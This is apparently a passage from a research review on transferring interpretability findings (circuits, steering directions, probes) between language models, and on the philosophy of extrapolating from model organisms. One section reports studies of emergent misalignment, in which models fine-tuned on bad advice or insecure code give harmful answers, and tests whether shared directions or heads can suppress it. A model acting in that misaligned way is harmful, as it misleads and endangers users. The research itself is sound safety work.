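The most carefully controlled evidence comes from following one circuit through several stages of training. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint at a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B", and the models often switched to the hinted answer. In three of the five models tested, resetting eight attention heads to their activity without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switches. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

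The heads were already present in the base models, most of which followed hints in plain text. In chat format, most base models could hardly answer the questions. Fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none containing hints, was enough to make it follow hints in chat format. It then followed them at least as often as a model fine-tuned from the same base on 939,000 examples.

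Gupta and colleagues also compared models just before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Hints had more influence after this stage in 12 of 13 comparisons. For two pairs of models, the team ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the heads that read the hint. When the hint was a suggested answer, this moved its influence 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. In a separate test, copying the base model's query and output weights for the important heads into a fine-tuned model changed almost nothing. Later training therefore seems to change how strongly a model uses these heads by changing their input rather than the heads themselves.

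The findings about the middle layers call for some caution. In one pair of models, the first set of random control layers also moved the result a lot, so the experiment failed a standard the team had set in advance. It passed with new controls that avoided a layer containing another key head. The circuit also played only a modest part in free-form answers.

The study also compared Meta's instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B with Tulu-3-8B. Hints raised the probability of the wrong answer by 15 to 16 percentage points less in Meta's model. Both start from the same base model, so the difference comes from their later training.

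### Training models to reason at length

Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer. Developers produce them by fine-tuning on worked solutions, by distillation (fine-tuning on the output of a stronger model) or by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared circuits before and after each kind of training. After distillation, about two-thirds of the original circuit's heads and all of its feed-forward blocks remained active, but many new heads joined them. Fine-tuning on worked solutions also added many heads, mostly in middle and late layers in a Qwen model and in early and middle layers in a Llama model. Reinforcement learning added few heads, and the active ones kept changing during training.

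The evidence that the new heads do the reasoning is weak. Removing several of them from a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics contest, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In the version with 7 billion parameters, removing such heads raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions lowered the smaller model's score to zero on all four tests, which looks like general damage. The team also found the circuits by contrasting how answers begin, for example "Okay, so I have this problem" against "To determine the molecular", so some of the heads may control the style of the answer more than its reasoning.

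Several studies suggest that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) steered a base model with directions for different kinds of reasoning step, and used a classifier taken from the reasoning model to decide when to apply each one. It concludes that reinforcement learning teaches this timing, while distillation changes the mechanisms themselves. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that setting just the first two tokens of a base model's answer could bring its performance close to that of its reinforcement-trained version. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a base model given 64 attempts per problem solved all 29 problems that had seemed solvable only after reinforcement learning.

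Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found cases where reinforcement learning does more than bring out existing abilities. They pretrained a transformer on an artificial system of rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew everything it had learned from. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems that it had rarely solved before, even when it had been given many more attempts. Similarly, when Qwen3-4B was trained to simplify logic circuits, it could find short solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. The two groups of results are compatible if brief training brings out existing abilities and longer training can build new strategies from them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found modest gains in reasoning from longer training.

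Most of this evidence is about behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a base model that finds the right answer once in 64 attempts uses the same circuit as the trained model. Studies of internal activity are still narrow. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained small models to play tic-tac-toe and found that reinforcement learning changed which features dominated the middle layers, without adding or removing information about the game's concepts. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning preserves circuits better than supervised fine-tuning. This fits Park and colleagues' results, but the paper covers only the attention heads of one model.

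For now, a base model's circuit is a reasonable first guess for the circuit in the same model after a short period of reinforcement learning, but a less reliable one after distillation. In both cases, the size of any effect needs to be measured again.

### What a controlled test would need

| Difference | What varied | What survived | What else stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | Checkpoints of Pythia models (Tigges and colleagues) | The steps of the algorithm, but not the heads that carry them out | Everything else |
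| Size | Pythia from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters (Tigges and colleagues) | Most kinds of head, but not their number | Training text and most of the recipe |
| Size | One model with 70 billion parameters (Lieberum and colleagues) | The research methods | No second circuit to compare |
| Attention design | Pythia and Qwen2.5 (Venkatesh) | The abilities, but not the number of heads needed | Approximate size only |
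| Model family | Qwen, Llama and Gemma (Bhardia and colleagues) | Sensitivity to the first digit | The form of the prompts |
| Model family | GPT-2, Pythia and Llama (Dotsinski and colleagues) | Competition between fact and copy, but not specialised heads in Llama | The form of the prompts |
| Fine-tuning on one task | GPT-2 small before and after (Chhabra and colleagues) | The roles of heads, with larger effects | Starting model |
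| Reinforcement learning | Models before and after the final stage (Gupta and colleagues) | Hint-following, usually stronger | Starting checkpoint |
| Distillation | Qwen models before and after (Park and colleagues) | About two-thirds of the heads | Architecture |

Circuits were best preserved between models that differed least. This may be because size and short periods of training matter less than architecture or data, or because models from different families differ in many ways at once. The studies can't separate these explanations.

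To test attention design properly, researchers would have to train two sets of models that differ only in whether heads share keys and values, using the same text in the same order, the same tokenizer and the same recipe. Each set would need several random seeds, because the seed alone can affect how many heads matter, as in He and colleagues' study. If attention design makes no difference, there is still a 50% chance that the shared design will appear more concentrated when researchers compare one model of each design. The chance that all the shared models will rank ahead of all the others is 1 in 20 with three of each and 1 in 252 with five of each.

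The measurements have to match too. Both sets of models should get the same prompts in the same format and be about equally good at the task. Each ablation should disable the same number of heads and leave predictions on unrelated text mostly intact.

Testing a stage of later training takes less compute, because researchers can start from one checkpoint and train copies with and without that stage. The copies without it should get an equal amount of other training. Otherwise, a change in the circuit could come from extra training of any kind.

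## Using one model's circuit or steering direction in another

To compare circuits across sizes, architectures and stages of training, researchers mostly ran the whole discovery procedure again on each model, as Lieberum and colleagues did with Chinchilla. They use the word "transfer" for this and for two more ambitious things:

| What the researcher does | What carries over | Access needed to the target |
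|---|---|---|
| Repeats the discovery procedure on the target | The method | Full access to its internals |
| Maps the source's result into the target | The result, after conversion | Its internal activity or parameters, to fit the map |
| Predicts the target's result in advance | The result | None to its internals |

Only mapping and prediction count as transport, because they are the only cases where the conclusion about the target model depends on the experiment on the source model. Of the two, only prediction would help an outsider who can see only a closed model's answers. Most recent experiments are about mapping.

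### Mapping a circuit into a larger model

In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use a five-step method to try to work out which components matter in a large model from which ones matter in a smaller model of the same family.

1. For some task, estimate the importance of every attention head and feed-forward block in the source model. Llama-3 1B has 528 of these components, so the result is a list of 528 scores.
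2. Multiply the list by an alignment matrix W, which has a row for each source component and a column for each target component. For Llama-3 3B, with 700 components, W has 369,600 entries. Each target component's score is a weighted sum of all the source scores.
3. Convert each target score into a number m between 0 and 1. These numbers form a soft mask.
4. Run the target on a corrupt prompt, and partly restore each component's activity from the clean prompt:

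   component's activity = m × clean activity + (1 − m) × corrupt activity

5. Adjust W to reduce the loss:

   loss = difference from the clean run's output probabilities + λ × average of m

The second term of the loss, weighted by a constant λ, penalises large masks. Without it, W could achieve a low loss by restoring every component. After training W on several tasks, a researcher can score the source on a new task and multiply the scores by W to rank the target's components for that task.

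To test a ranking, the team kept only the top-ranked components and measured the faithfulness of the resulting circuit at different sizes. The circuit performance ratio is the average faithfulness over all sizes. An untrained, random W scored 0.25. The table shows the results for Llama-3 1B and 3B when W had not been trained on the task being tested. Direct attribution means estimating importance in the 3B model itself.

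| Task | Direct attribution | Mapped from 1B | Mapped, with source scores shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

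The mapped circuits beat direct attribution on average, but only because of arithmetic, where direct attribution did no better than a random W. On the other four tasks, direct attribution averaged 0.44 and the mapped circuits 0.41. The held-out tasks were not entirely new, since the team trained W on subtraction before testing it on addition, and vice versa.

The controls show that the method uses information from the source. Shuffling the source's scores lowered the average to 0.30, and shuffling the columns of W lowered it to 0.27. A fixed W that matched layers by relative depth scored 0.25 on every task. On the indirect-object task, though, using the correct source scores made almost no difference.

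The method did much worse than direct attribution for larger gaps in size and for the Qwen2.5 family:

| Source and target | Direct attribution | Mapped, task held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 |

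Within Llama-3, the mapped scores hardly change, but direct attribution works much better on the 8B model than on the 3B one. Mapping therefore compares well on 3B in large part because direct attribution does poorly there. Shao and colleagues suggest that mapping can outperform direct attribution because attribution gives cleaner results in small models. Their figures don't fit this well, since direct attribution scored only 0.31 on the 1B model, the smallest of the three.

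They also tried the GPT-2 family, where the circuit for indirect object identification is the best understood of all. Direct attribution scored 1.42 on GPT-2 medium and 1.30 on GPT-2 large. Scores can exceed 1 because some partial circuits do the task better than the full model. Circuits mapped from a smaller GPT-2 scored 0.25, the same as with a random W, and training W on the task raised this to at most 0.30.

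The researcher still has to intervene on the target, because training W takes many runs of the target with part of its activity replaced. This requires the same access as direct attribution. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the method saves computation only if the researcher reuses one W for many tasks.

### Converting a direction

The linear maps that convert steering directions between models consist of a matrix M and an offset b, which researchers fit to the activity at one layer of each model on the same texts:

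target activity ≈ M × source activity + b

Suppose a map converts one model's states into another's by multiplying by a matrix M and adding an offset. A steering direction is a difference between two states, so the offset cancels and the converted direction is M times the original. SharedSAE links models' coordinates in a more elaborate way, through a common list of features.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that a probe needs a different conversion. A linear probe with weights w computes the score w · h from the activity h. To use it on the target, a researcher needs the reverse map, which estimates the source's activity from the target's. If N is the matrix of that map, then:

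w · (N × target activity) = (Nᵀw) · target activity

The converted probe is therefore Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is N with its rows and columns swapped.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, train the maps in both directions at once. Their training loss adds each map's error to the error after a round trip, so that each map nearly undoes the other. To check how much information survives, they joined the early layers of GPT-2 small to the late layers of GPT-2 medium. The combined model had a loss of 3.08 on ordinary text, compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 small and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium. The larger model's late layers could use the smaller model's activity, but the combination was no better than the smaller model alone.

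Another method, Emb2Emb, doesn't require running the models on any text. It relies on the vectors that each model uses to score possible next tokens, as described in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025). The researcher fits a map between the two models' vectors for 100,000 tokens, then applies it to the steering direction. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used this method within the GPT-2 family and to steer Llama-3 8B with directions from the 1B and 3B models. In most cases, the converted direction had a similar effect to the target model's own direction.

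### How well converted directions work

Results within one model family are mixed. Chen and colleagues made Gemma-2 models answer English prompts in another language, using a direction converted between the 2B and 9B versions. The converted directions steered well for some languages and barely at all for others, and tended to work better for more common languages. Directions for following formatting instructions worked less well. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also steered Gemma 9B with directions from a smaller model. Its conversion worked better from a list of features than from the smaller model's raw activity.

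The texts used to fit the map matter a lot when the two models come from different families. Armstrong and colleagues tested this with a direction that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. They found the direction in one model using 50 labelled questions, converted it with the map, and used it to choose among the target model's four answer options. They then divided the gain in accuracy by the gain from the target's own direction.

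With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the converted direction achieved 77% of the possible gain on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but only 16% on a set of science questions, where the 95% interval included zero. The map's training texts included 600 of these science questions without candidate answers, whereas the direction is applied to a question followed by an answer. Adding unlabelled question-and-answer texts to the training set raised the results to 98% on TruthfulQA and 88% on the science questions. Random directions gave no gain.

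The practical benefit is that the target needs no labelled data. For the science questions, the converted direction was about as useful as 25 labelled questions in the target. The team used this direction only to read the target's activity, not to steer it.

Detecting a concept with a direction taken from another model seems easier than steering with it. Sadeghi and Becker converted directions for truthfulness and sentiment between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, using maps fitted on neutral text. They set the steering strength so that every direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. Otherwise, a direction could look better just because it disturbed the model more.

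Converted probes kept 81% to 91% of the performance of the target's own probes, measured above chance. Converted steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect, and did worse than the matching probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of this gap comes from the scale, which has a ceiling that the target's own probes nearly reached. On a scale without a ceiling, the converted probes kept 65% to 79% and did better than the steering directions in nine of the 12 comparisons. Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which fitted texts about the two concepts less well than neutral text.

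The same study tried a protective use, steering models to say "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. The target model's own direction raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model was wrong and unsure. Converted directions produced 30% to 79% of that increase. Random directions matched for side effects produced about 6% to 30% of it, depending on the model, so the weakest converted directions may have been no better than random ones.

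Random baselines are just as important for interpreting simple success rates. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Agarwal (2026) of all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Converted directions, at the best strength for each pair, succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the target models' own directions and 65.7% for a baseline. The advantage of the converted directions was not statistically significant.

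The strongest evidence for specific effects comes from steering towards single words. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) gave each word a vector at a chosen layer, pointing in the direction that most raises the model's tendency to produce it. They fitted a rotation between two models' vectors on 6,000 words, then used it to convert the vectors of 300 other words. Steering towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor", so they compared these side effects on about 2,500 other words.

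Across 56 pairs of models from different families, the converted vector's side effects correlated with those of the target's own vector at 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late layers. The best linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, and shuffling the words before fitting the rotation reduced the correlation to about zero. A linear map between the models' final token vectors, which doesn't use anything the layers in between have learned, reached 0.68 at both depths. A fifth to a third of the way through the models, that map reached less than 0.5, while maps between the word vectors stayed around 0.85. The experiment covers only single-token words, mostly in base models, so it doesn't show that a direction for something like honesty would convert as well.

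### Whether misaligned fine-tunes share a direction

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If separately fine-tuned models developed it in the same way, a safeguard found in one might work in the others.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared the average activity behind misaligned and aligned answers in several fine-tunes, and the resulting directions had a cosine similarity mostly above 0.8. They didn't need a map between the models because fine-tunes of one base model largely keep its coordinates. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) report in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* that Soligo's team could also suppress the misaligned behaviour in one fine-tune with a direction from another.

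In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that this holds only for similar training data. In fine-tunes of Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but the direction from insecure code had a similarity of −0.04 with the medical one. Format accounted for part of the difference. The team fine-tuned a Qwen model separately on the medical advice and on the same advice rewritten as code, and the two directions had a similarity of only 0.46.

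Researchers also tried to reduce misalignment in one fine-tuned model by removing a direction found in another fine-tune of the same base model. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. A comparison with random directions would show whether the increase was specific to the insecure-code direction.

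Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked 368 attention heads in each version by how far each moved the model's activity towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five in all three versions. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number of such heads would be less than 0.001 (5³/368²).

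Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with the base model's outputs lowered the rate of misaligned answers:

| Fine-tuned on | Before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between fine-tunes. Haseeb and Tahir inserted these heads' outputs from one fine-tune into another and measured how much the model preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one. The inserted outputs had between 0.59 and 1.19 times the effect of the model's own.

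These results come from nine test prompts. All three datasets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues would also expect similar directions in that case. Including a model fine-tuned on insecure code would be a harder test.

There is less reason to expect different base models to share a direction. Armstrong and colleagues describe a study by Syed (2026), who mapped a misalignment direction across four model families. The mapped direction changed the target models' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much.

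Li and colleagues also showed a way to predict a fine-tuned model's behavior without examining that model. They used the base model's activity to measure how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful for prompts closer to that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) likewise used activity recorded before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned a model's answers would be afterward.

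The correlation of −0.73 partly comes from averaging, because the team grouped up to 20 prompts at a time. They also reported the best layer for each model. Distance barely predicted the effect of rewording a prompt. Even so, a developer could use this method to choose which prompts to test before fine-tuning a model. But the method predicts behaviour from observations, so the developer could not use it to learn what ablating a head would do.

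### Control without a shared mechanism

A converted direction that changes the target model's behaviour is good evidence that researchers can control that behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the two models produce the behaviour in the same way, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker likewise describe conversion as a test of what a direction does in the target, not of whether the two models' representations are identical.

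Armstrong and colleagues go further and treat successful conversion of a steering direction as evidence that the mechanism itself corresponds. Their proof covers only the layers that the map links, which suggests a weaker conclusion. After conversion, the direction's effect depends on the target's later layers. The experiment doesn't involve the source's later layers, so the result would be the same even if those layers used the direction quite differently.

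Murphy and Brostow's results give some idea of how different the later layers can be. A converted word vector had much the same side effects as the target's own vector, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.78. But when they steered each model with its own vector for the same word, the two models' side effects correlated at only about 0.45. A researcher using the source's side effects to predict the target's would have had to rely on this weaker correlation.

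A mapped circuit has the same limitation. High faithfulness shows that the chosen components are enough for the target to do the task, but not that each one does the job of a particular component in the source, because W can spread one source component's score over hundreds of target components. Makou and colleagues found that many different sets of connections can do the same job, so the target may be using a different mechanism. To show that the two models share a mechanism, a researcher would have to predict from the source what each matched component does in the target, and check those predictions by intervening on the components one at a time.

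## How much must be known about the target model first

To map a circuit or a steering direction into a target model, researchers need access to its internal activity, and with that access they can usually repeat the original experiment on the target instead. Researchers without it need another reason to think that the source model's result holds in the target.

Scientists who test chemicals on rats because they can't test them on people have the same problem. They have to know something about people already to tell whether the results in rats will apply to them. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews Steel's book and suggests that many difficulties in research on language models are questions about the limits of extrapolation.

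### The circle, premise by premise

The argument runs as follows:

1. Extrapolating from a source is worthwhile only if researchers can't learn what they want to know by studying the target directly.
2. A causal finding carries over only if the source and the target are alike in the respects that the causal relationship depends on.
3. To know that they are alike in those respects, researchers must know the mechanism in the target.
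4. Researchers who know the mechanism in the target already know the causal relationship there.

If all of this is true, researchers can justify an extrapolation only once they know enough about the target model that they no longer need to extrapolate. Suppose they want to know whether a target model depends on name mover heads as GPT-2 small does. To show that the two models are alike, they would have to find heads in the target that copy the right name and test whether the model's answers depend on them, which is the experiment the extrapolation was supposed to replace.

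Steel rejects the third premise because partial knowledge of the target's mechanism may be enough. The first premise is also too strong. Reiss (2018) points out in *Against external validity* that researchers can usually study the target in some way, but turn to a substitute because they expect to learn more from it. The fourth premise fails when one mechanism hides or reverses the effect of another, a problem that *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* calls masking. Someone who knew every step of one mechanism in the target might still not know the overall effect of intervening on it.

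Some researchers avoid the circle by assuming that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, which Steel calls simple induction. This resembles the claim that experiments on GPT-2 small transfer easily to most language models because its architecture is representative. Trott objects that simple induction makes extrapolation easiest to justify when researchers know least, because they are then unaware of any relevant differences. Reiss accepts it for effects so large that differences between individuals hardly matter, such as the effect of a parachute on someone falling from a plane, but few ablations have effects that large.

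### Comparing only the stages that matter

Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce in spoiled food. They cause cancer in rats, but experiments found no such effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins get liver cancer more often, but many of them also have hepatitis B, another cause of liver cancer. Researchers could not ethically settle the question by giving people the poison, so they had to work out whether people are more like rats or mice.

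Researchers compared how mice, rats and people process the toxin. The first stage is similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxify the product very effectively, while rats and people do not. In rats, the product then binds to DNA and causes a particular kind of mutation, and researchers found the same mutation in human cells exposed to the toxin in a dish. They concluded that rats were a better guide than mice to the toxin's effects in people.

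Steel calls this method comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the source, then compare it with the target only at stages where the two are likely to differ and where a difference would affect the outcome. The aflatoxin mechanism is roughly:

exposure → first stage of metabolism → second stage → DNA damage → cancer

If a toxin damages DNA in human cells as it does in rat cells, any differences at earlier stages were too small to prevent the damage, so researchers don't have to examine each one. This works if DNA damage is a bottleneck, a stage that every route from the toxin to cancer passes through.

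Russo (2009) explains in *Comparative process tracing* that Steel's formal result establishes only that a cause promotes an effect in at least some of the target population, and that it requires the source's mechanism to have no parts working against each other. Estimating the size of the effect takes more evidence. Trott notes that human cells had more of the DNA damage than rat cells, so the effect in rats might be a minimum for people. But he adds that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells in living animals, which could itself explain the difference.

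### Tracing a process in a language model

Transformers have few narrow bottlenecks, because information can often reach the answer without passing through any particular attention head. All information from the earlier layers must pass through the residual stream, but only the whole stream, across every position in the text, captures all of it. Comparing all that activity between two models would take far more work than checking human cells for one kind of mutation.

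A researcher who can record the target's activity can still check a narrower point, such as whether the final position carries information about which name occurred twice. If that information is absent, the target is probably not using GPT-2 small's method. If it is present, the researcher still has to find out whether later layers use it.

A researcher who can see only the target model's answers can look for distinctive marks, which Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, describes as signs that should appear if a mechanism is at work and, ideally, only then. One such sign of GPT-2 small's circuit is the jump in errors when an extra sentence makes both names repeat. If a closed model made many errors on the same prompts but few on ordinary sentences, that would be better evidence of a shared method than high accuracy alone. It would still be weak evidence, because a different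 mechanism could fail on the same prompts. A model could also have GPT-2 small's circuit but avoid the errors because a second mechanism corrects them.

### Why partial knowledge may not be enough

Khosrowi's main criticism is of methods that reweight a source's results to fit the target, as in the transport formula for age. These methods adjust for how common something is in the target, but they assume that it has the same influence there as in the source. For example, suppose that the accuracy lost by ablating a head in the source model depends on the number of names in the prompt:

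accuracy lost = 10 points + 5 points × number of names

Ablating the head lowers the source's score by 20 points when prompts contain two names on average. If prompts to the target contain four, reweighting predicts a drop of 30 points. But if the number of names makes no difference in the target, the drop there could be only 10 points. To find out, a researcher would have to ablate the head in the target on prompts with different numbers of names, which would measure the drop directly and make the source's results unnecessary.

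Khosrowi also argues that comparative process tracing worked for aflatoxins partly because people had already eaten them. Researchers could observe both the suspected cause and the suspected effect, and only had to decide whether the first had caused the second. He calls this attributive extrapolation. Predictive extrapolation concerns an intervention that the target has never undergone.

His example of predictive extrapolation is a programme that gives people free bed nets to prevent malaria. It succeeds in one region because people hang the nets over their beds, but people elsewhere might use them for fishing. If nobody in the new region has ever received a net, even a large survey of malaria cases there can't show what people would do with one. Ablations raise the same problem because they never happen when a model is used normally.

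Khosrowi suggests using other kinds of evidence. Researchers could test the insecticide on mosquitoes caught in the new region, or ask residents how they would use the nets. For a closed model, the nearest equivalent of asking residents may be asking the engineers who trained it. If they used dropout, for instance, the model may be more likely to have backup heads. Such evidence can make an assumption more plausible, but Khosrowi doesn't expect it to show how large an effect is.

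Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, are more pessimistic. They list four problems, and each has a counterpart in research on language models:

| Problem | Medical example | Counterpart in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete | Drugs that steadied the heartbeat were expected to save lives, but more patients died | The indirect object circuit leaves the feed-forward blocks unexplained |
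| Results from controlled conditions may not hold elsewhere | St John's wort activates certain liver enzymes in the laboratory, but it did not lower the levels of steroids they break down in a clinical study | Researchers find circuits with template prompts, while users write freely |
| Mechanisms can behave paradoxically | Drugs for epilepsy sometimes cause seizures | Copy suppression heads hurt GPT-2 small at indirect object identification but help Pythia |
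| Comparing mechanisms leads back to the circle | Showing that people process aflatoxin like rats took studies of human samples | Showing that a head has the same role takes an intervention on the target |

In a trial of two drugs for irregular heartbeats, 4.5% of patients taking either drug died of heart rhythm problems or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those taking a placebo. The drugs had set off a harmful mechanism that nobody had suspected.

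Howick and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the human studies made the aflatoxin experiments on rats redundant. They themselves complain that one of those studies used only human blood samples and measured no clinical outcome, so it could not show by itself that aflatoxin causes cancer in people. The rat experiments linked the metabolism of aflatoxin to cancer, and the human samples showed that people metabolize it in a similar way. Neither was enough alone, so Steel's method seems to escape the circle here, although it leaves some uncertainty.

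Evidence about mechanisms is often more useful for rejecting an extrapolation than for supporting one. Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, consider it trustworthy for rejecting extrapolations and highly questionable for supporting them. One relevant difference can be enough to reject an extrapolation, whereas supporting one means ruling out every difference that matters. Howick and colleagues give the example of benoxaprofen, a drug that worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients. Doctors already knew that the liver, which breaks the drug down, works less well in frail old people, so they could have foreseen the danger without knowing everything else about how the drug acts.

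### Starting from the target

Reiss thinks researchers should start with a hypothesis about the target and ask what evidence it needs, rather than treat this as a problem of extrapolation. They tend to establish a claim about the source first and then ask whether it extends to the target.

Part of his case is a calculation. Suppose the best direct study of the target would make a hypothesis 70% likely to be true, and inference from source to target is 85% reliable. The finding about the source must then be more than 82% likely to be true for the indirect route to do better (0.82 × 0.85 ≈ 0.70). For a closed model, a direct study may involve little more than reading the model's answers, so the probability it gives could be far below 70%. The calculation also assumes that a researcher uses only one route, although the two can be combined.

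On Reiss's approach, experiments on a substitute can still help, for instance by suggesting a hypothesis or making it more specific. Vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, caused a rare liver tumour called angiosarcoma in laboratory rodents. Doctors later found the same tumour in exposed people, and because it is so rare, other causes were unlikely. The experiments on GPT-2 small could be useful in the same way. They point to an unusual error, on sentences where both names repeat, that an outsider would otherwise have no reason to look for in a closed model.

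Animal experiments can also provide direct support when they have a track record. According to the International Agency for Research on Cancer, every known human carcinogen that researchers have adequately tested in animals causes cancer in at least one species. We would therefore expect a chemical that causes cancer in people to test positive in animals, although a chemical that tests positive could harm only animals. Circuit research has no comparable record, because researchers have looked for only a few mechanisms in both small and large models.

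### Four strategies from pharmacology

*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares four ways to argue from animals to people:

| Strategy | Reason to expect the same result in the target | Equivalent for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Enumerative induction | Many other species respond this way | Many models have the circuit |
| Comparative process tracing | The mechanisms match where they were most likely to differ | The target matches the source at the decisive steps of the circuit |
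| Phylogenetic reasoning | The source and target inherited the mechanism from a common ancestor | Both models come from one base model |
| Robustness analysis | Species that differ in many relevant ways all respond this way | Models with different designs, data and training all have the circuit |

Enumeration and robustness analysis both use many cases, but enumeration only counts them. Robustness analysis depends on the cases having different peculiarities, because unrelated peculiarities are unlikely to all produce the same result. Finding a circuit in ten Pythia models with different seeds shows that the circuit doesn't depend on one particular seed, but it could still depend on Pythia's training data. Finding the induction procedure in both transformers and Mamba is better evidence that the procedure doesn't depend on attention heads, even though the models compared shared their training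 text.

Exceptions are informative too. Compactin, the first statin, barely lowered cholesterol in rats. Akira Endo, who discovered the drug, and his colleagues found that rats respond by making more of the enzyme it blocks. This suggested that the drug would work in species that don't compensate this way, and it did work in dogs and monkeys. Similarly, if ablating a circuit harms four models but not a fifth, researchers should find out what the fifth does differently before relying on the majority result.

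Even a close match between mechanisms can mislead. The target of the experimental antibody TGN1412 has exactly the same outer structure in monkeys and people. Yet six volunteers had a catastrophic immune reaction to one five-hundredth of the dose that had appeared safe in monkeys. A likely explanation is that one type of human immune cell carries the antibody's target while the equivalent monkey cell does not, so people had a second mechanism that responded to the drug, in addition to the one researchers had studied.

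The paper concludes that extrapolation is safer for effects on single components than for effects on a whole organism. Yeast, for example, is a useful guide to how statins affect certain genes, although it has no heart or arteries. This suggests that a finding about what a head attends to should carry over between language models more safely than a finding about how ablating the head changes the answer. The paper's conclusion also partly answers Howick and colleagues, whose worries about complexity apply mostly to effects on the whole organism.

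### Whether language models have ancestors

Phylogenetic reasoning needs the least information about the target. Levy and Currie's *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* illustrates it with the colossal squid, which lives so deep that nobody has measured the metabolism of a living one. Biologists estimated it from smaller squid in the same family, inferring that the family's common ancestor had the same kind of metabolism and that the colossal squid had kept it. The argument works because organisms reliably copy their genes between generations, and evolution rarely changes the most basic traits.

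Fine-tuning allows something close to this kind of inference, which Levy and Currie consider more or less unique to biology. A fine-tuned model starts with an exact copy of its base model's parameters, and training often changes them only slightly. Inheritance explains why fine-tuned models tend to keep their base model's circuits, and why steering directions can work across different fine-tunes of one base. Researchers have an advantage over biologists because they may be able to download the ancestor. If a company builds a closed product on an open base model, outsiders can experiment on the base. However, the strongest closed models have closed bases. Inheritance is also a better guide to which components matter than to how much they matter, as the fine-tuned GPT-2 small showed.

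A shared teacher is a weaker reason to extrapolate. If a distilled model started from a different base model than its teacher, it has none of the teacher's parameters. It may learn to give the same answers by another method, so its own base model is probably a better guide to its circuits.

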